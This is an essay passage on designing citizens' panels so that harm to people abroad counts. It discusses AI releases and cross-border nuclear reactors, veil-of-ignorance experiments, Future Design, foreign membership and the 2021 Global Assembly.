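Fear for their own families could also lead panellists to protect foreigners. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so many panellists would arrive believing that their families are in danger. That belief alone would lead them to refuse a risky release, which would make people in other countries safer even if nobody on the panel had thought about them. In AIPI's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them, although the statement gave no argument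 against, which probably raised agreement.

Foreigners' most reliable protection at present seems to be that panel members believe they are in danger too. An American panel might learn that its own hospitals have installed a security fix and that hospitals in Lagos haven't, or that the government has stockpiled a vaccine for Americans. Expected deaths would then fall at home but not abroad, and people in Lagos would have to rely on the panel's willingness to protect foreigners.

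## What panel designs would make harm abroad count?

The easiest remedy is to write harm abroad into the remit and the briefing papers, because members can't weigh something that nobody mentions. If members know about the harm and still discount it, imagining that they could be any of the people affected seems to help, at least right afterwards. Giving foreigners seats is more direct, but there is little evidence on how this works in a national panel, and somebody has to decide which foreigners to include.

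### Estimates and witnesses

If panel members are likely to underestimate harm abroad, a government can require an estimate of it for each country. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty among mostly European states, is a precedent. A member state planning a nuclear power station must assess any significant harm the station is likely to do across the border and give people in the affected areas the same chance to comment as its own public. South Korea and Japan haven't joined the treaty.

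The aid surveys suggest that one figure can change opinions, but that people may return to their old beliefs within days. An assembly that meets monthly should probably see the estimate again just before it votes.

Estimating harm by country can also backfire. In the example of the AI release, some members could switch from refusing to approving once they learn that 95 per cent of the victims would live abroad. The breakdown protects foreigners if members care about them and had underestimated the danger. If members don't care, they learn from it that approval is fairly safe for their own country. Organisers could hardly justify hiding the breakdown, so they would also need a way to counter indifference.

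Witnesses from the places at risk might help with both. The Norwegian panel heard from Zambian farmers, but there was no comparison group without them, so their effect is unknown. A reactor panel could question the official who would have to evacuate Fukuoka. An AI panel could ask someone who runs a hospital's computers in Lagos how long a security fix takes to install, since there are no survivors of an AI disaster to invite yet. Such witnesses would probably be more useful live. A world assembly on climate in 2021 relied on recorded talks by experts, and Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that this gave members little chance to question the evidence.

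### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in that society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into a short exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Participants first imagine that they have an equal chance of being each person affected, and say what they would selfishly want. Then they answer the original question, knowing who they are. A control group answers only the original question.

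If you imagine being equally likely to be anyone affected, you would choose the option that saves the most people even if you were selfish, because it gives you the best odds of being saved. An impartial person, with a w of 1, would make the same choice when only the number of lives is at stake. The interesting result is how much the imagined choice still influences people once they know who they are again.

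One of the seven experiments involved foreigners. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes how Americans chose between a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India for $200 and one that could cure one person in the United States. The researchers then picked one participant at random and sent $200 to the charity that person had chosen. According to *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020), people doing the exercise imagined a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. They then chose the Indian charity more often than the control group did.

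Someone who cares only about the number of cures should choose India if 2 × w > 1, so the exercise apparently moved some people's w from below 0.5 to above it. But the Indian charity was also the more effective one, so the exercise may have made people count patients more carefully without making them care more about Indians. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with both charities in the United States. If the exercise shifted choices just as much, its effect would be coming from more careful counting.

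Another experiment suggests that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) recall how 735 people judged whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. One group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people. The control group also reasoned about probabilities, but imagined having a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The first group was then more willing to save the pedestrians.

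The exercise also seems to work on people with a personal stake. In two newer studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, Americans considered a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80, so the choice was between 15 more years of life and 55. Older participants opposed giving it to the younger patient, but favoured it after the exercise. People of different nationalities can disagree in a similarly self-serving way. Huang and colleagues cite a study of climate costs in which Chinese and American participants agreed that the United States should pay more than China, but the Chinese put the American share much higher. That study also suggested that a veil of ignorance can reduce the bias.

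### Would the effect survive until the vote?

For a panel that meets for months, the effect would have to last. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Players harvested trees in groups of four, some from much better positions than others, and each chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible. Most of the studies also tested whether players kept to their choice. In a study with 890 people, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high among players who didn't yet know their position.

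After the game, the researchers moved everyone to a new position and asked again, so some players who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by that choice. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66 per cent kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. That is encouraging, but the second choice came straight after the game, not weeks later. In an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), people's status changed over five rounds, and self-interest affected their choices as soon as they learned where they stood.

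The effect doesn't appear in every experiment either. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) summarises experiments in which people chose before or after learning their role. Several found that people chose more generously before learning it, while others found mixed results or no difference. In the tree game, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, though only 235 people took part in that version.

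Most of these participants decided alone, unlike members of a mini-public. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer that did include discussion. With real money at stake, 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a rule for sharing income before they knew which income they would get. Frohlich and his colleagues found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the average. So groups can deliberate behind a veil, but applying the result to people abroad is an extrapolation because these students were dividing money among themselves.

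### When impartiality permits harm

A veil of ignorance could also make a panel more willing to harm foreigners. People who did Huang's exercise were more willing to push one person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. The exercise may likewise lead members to approve a reactor that would benefit many people and endanger fewer, even if those in danger live in another country and get none of the electricity.

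Miller argues that a country may discount its help to foreigners but not serious harm to them. A panel that follows this distinction can refuse a reactor that an impartial panel would approve, so a veil exercise could turn its refusal into an approval. Organisers who share Miller's view might prefer witnesses, or a remit that limits the danger the country may impose on anyone abroad.

The footbridge result is poor evidence of concern for strangers. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial about matters such as giving to charity. The donation to India is much closer to what a panel on harm abroad would need.

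Participants in Huang's veil-of-ignorance experiments knew their exact odds. *Moral Decision Making* criticises this because it turns a moral decision into a matter of known risk. A panel on AI, however, wouldn't know whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and reasoning behind a veil of ignorance couldn't tell them.

### Speaking for people who aren't there

Members can also speak for absent people. In Japan, researchers working on what they call Future Design ask some participants to represent people who will live decades from now. Their first experiments were in the laboratory, where small groups chose between keeping more for themselves and leaving more for later groups. RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) reports that 85 per cent of choices favoured later groups when every member played a person from the future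 over several rounds of decisions. The figure was the same when nobody played a role but the three members had to explain their decision to the next generation.

The second version may be more useful for a national panel because it requires an audience but no acting. A panel on the Korean reactors could send its reasons to a group of citizens in Fukuoka, who would reply before the final vote. The laboratory participants made their choices immediately, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

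Local governments have since used Future Design. Yahaba, a town of 28,000 people, used it to draw up a plan for 2060, and some residents deliberated as if they were townspeople living in that year. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) reports a similar exercise with municipal policymakers.

All of this concerns future people and applies to foreigners only by analogy. The imagined residents of Yahaba in 2060 are compatriots, and some of them will be participants' own grandchildren. People may find it much easier to speak for them than for strangers in another country, especially a rival one. Foreigners also already exist, so a panel could invite a Japanese evacuee to speak for herself instead of asking a Korean to play her, who may misrepresent her.

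### A different question, or different members

A remit can stop a panel from leaving foreigners out, but nobody has randomly assigned panels to different remits to measure how much this changes their votes. The German climate assembly, whose remit mentioned other countries, voted to pay for damage abroad, and the British one, whose remit didn't, made no such proposal, but the two also differed in speakers, voting rules and much else. The wording probably has to be quite specific, since members can satisfy a request to "consider global effects" with one sentence in the preamble. A stricter remit would require members to say how much expected harm in each country they were willing to accept, and why.

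Giving foreigners seats on the panel goes further, but a few foreign members can't do much by voting. If 100 home members split 60 to 40 in favour of releasing an AI system, 20 foreign members who all vote against it only produce a tie. Their influence would have to come mainly from what they say in the discussions.

Foreign members wouldn't necessarily be impartial either. A Japanese member of a Korean reactor panel has good reason to oppose the reactor, since she bears some of the risk and gets none of the electricity. If she gives little weight to Koreans' benefit from that electricity, she is discounting foreigners too. Mixed membership may balance one group's partiality against another's without making anyone's w equal to 1.

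### Who counts as affected?

The usual argument for giving foreigners seats on the panel is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It fits the intuition that people in Fukuoka should have some influence over a reactor that could drive them from their homes. Its main difficulty is that the panel's decision determines who is affected. If the panel approves the reactor, people in Fukuoka are at risk, but if it refuses, the people most affected are Koreans who pay more for electricity or lose their jobs. The organisers have to choose the members before anybody knows which group the decision will affect.

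Even a single outcome can be counted in several ways. The table divides 100 seats on a reactor panel, using the Kori-3 simulation and a South Korean population of about 52 million.

| Who gets a say | South Korea | Japan | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizens of the country that decides | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| people displaced in the simulation | 36 | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| those displaced abroad, plus everyone in South Korea | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

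Japan has a majority on a Korean panel under the second rule and about one seat in eight under the third. The simulation's figures are also averages over twelve weather patterns, so the split of seats would change with the wind.

One response is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In a 2007 article, Goodin argued that this is the only consistent version of the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and that it would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. Such broad inclusion is absurd for a bus timetable and impractical for a reactor, but it seems less strange for an AI system that could kill people in every country.

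### A panel drawn from the whole world

In 2021 a group of civil society organisations tried to assemble such a panel. They used an algorithm to pick 100 points on the world map, and a local organisation near each point looked for candidates, sometimes by approaching people in the street. The organisers wanted a group that roughly matched the world's population in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. According to Global Assembly process plans, 98 people took part. They met online for 68 hours between October and December, and each had help with translation and technology.

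The Global Assembly's question was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way. "Humanity" includes people in every country, so the wording excludes no one as a foreigner. But Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* explains that a committee of experts, not the members, chose the question. The committee also prepared the information booklet.

The members wrote a declaration and presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. *Global Assembly demands climate action* reports that the declaration called for the most affected people and territories, including indigenous peoples, small farmers and the least developed countries, to have more say in climate decisions. One member, Mulki Devi, a farmer from Bihar in India, had argued for this from experience. In remarks printed by the Global Assembly (2022), she described crops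 lost to heat and changing rainfall, and asked that those who suffer most have a place in decisions.

Curato and colleagues found that the assembly was better at teaching its members than at getting them to deliberate. Many treated the facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates. English was the common language, the translations varied in quality, and some members struggled with power cuts or bad connections. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or denied climate change, and the researchers suspect that the choice of experts contributed to this. The assembly drew some attention at the conference but had trouble influencing the negotiations. (The lead researcher had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and the team mostly interviewed disadvantaged members, so a typical member may have had an easier time.)

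The assembly also took a lot of work to run, with more than 50 people supporting 98 members. And a lottery of this size can easily miss the people most at risk. With 100 seats for almost 8 billion people, a country as big as South Korea would get less than one seat on average. Curato and colleagues recommend guaranteeing seats for the worst-affected areas. The lottery would then have to favour some places over others, and organisers would again have to decide who is affected.

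Mellier and Wilson want to make the format permanent (*A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, 2023). A second assembly, with 105 members, began work on food and climate on 17 January 2026 (*Climate and food from a global perspective*, 2026) and had finished its transnational sessions by late March (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026).

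On AI, the nearest equivalents are the company forums on chatbots and agents, which covered several countries but weren't about catastrophe. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed a global assembly among five options for public involvement. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a newer plan, published in July 2026 for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would connect community assemblies to the official talks through a permanent "citizens' track". The track is meant to avoid the problem faced by the climate assembly, which had to find its own way into a conference that hadn't asked for its advice. The team behind the plan also collected case studies of more than 80 exercises on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

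### The price at home

A national panel has influence partly because it resembles the voters. President Moon could accept the verdict on the reactors as the judgement of 471 ordinary South Koreans. He would have found that much harder if 52% of the members had been Japanese. Even without foreign members, a panel that refuses a popular project for the sake of people abroad is easy for opponents to attack, and a government worried about the next election may ignore it. Foreigners could then be less protected than they would have been by a more cautious recommendation.

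Opponents could also reasonably object that organisers who steer a panel have chosen its result. If the remit instructs members to count foreigners equally, the organisers have already settled a moral question that many people would want the panel to debate. A veil exercise does something similar less openly, because giving members equal odds of being anyone assumes that everyone counts the same.

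A requirement to estimate the harm is easier to defend, because it doesn't tell anyone how much weight to give that harm. A government can also point out that international law already obliges it to take care not to cause serious harm across its borders. Organisers could go further and have members vote on two questions: whether the project is good for the country, and whether it is acceptable to everyone it puts at risk. If they published both results and counted any foreign members' votes separately, a government could still put its own citizens first, but voters at home and abroad would know it had done so.
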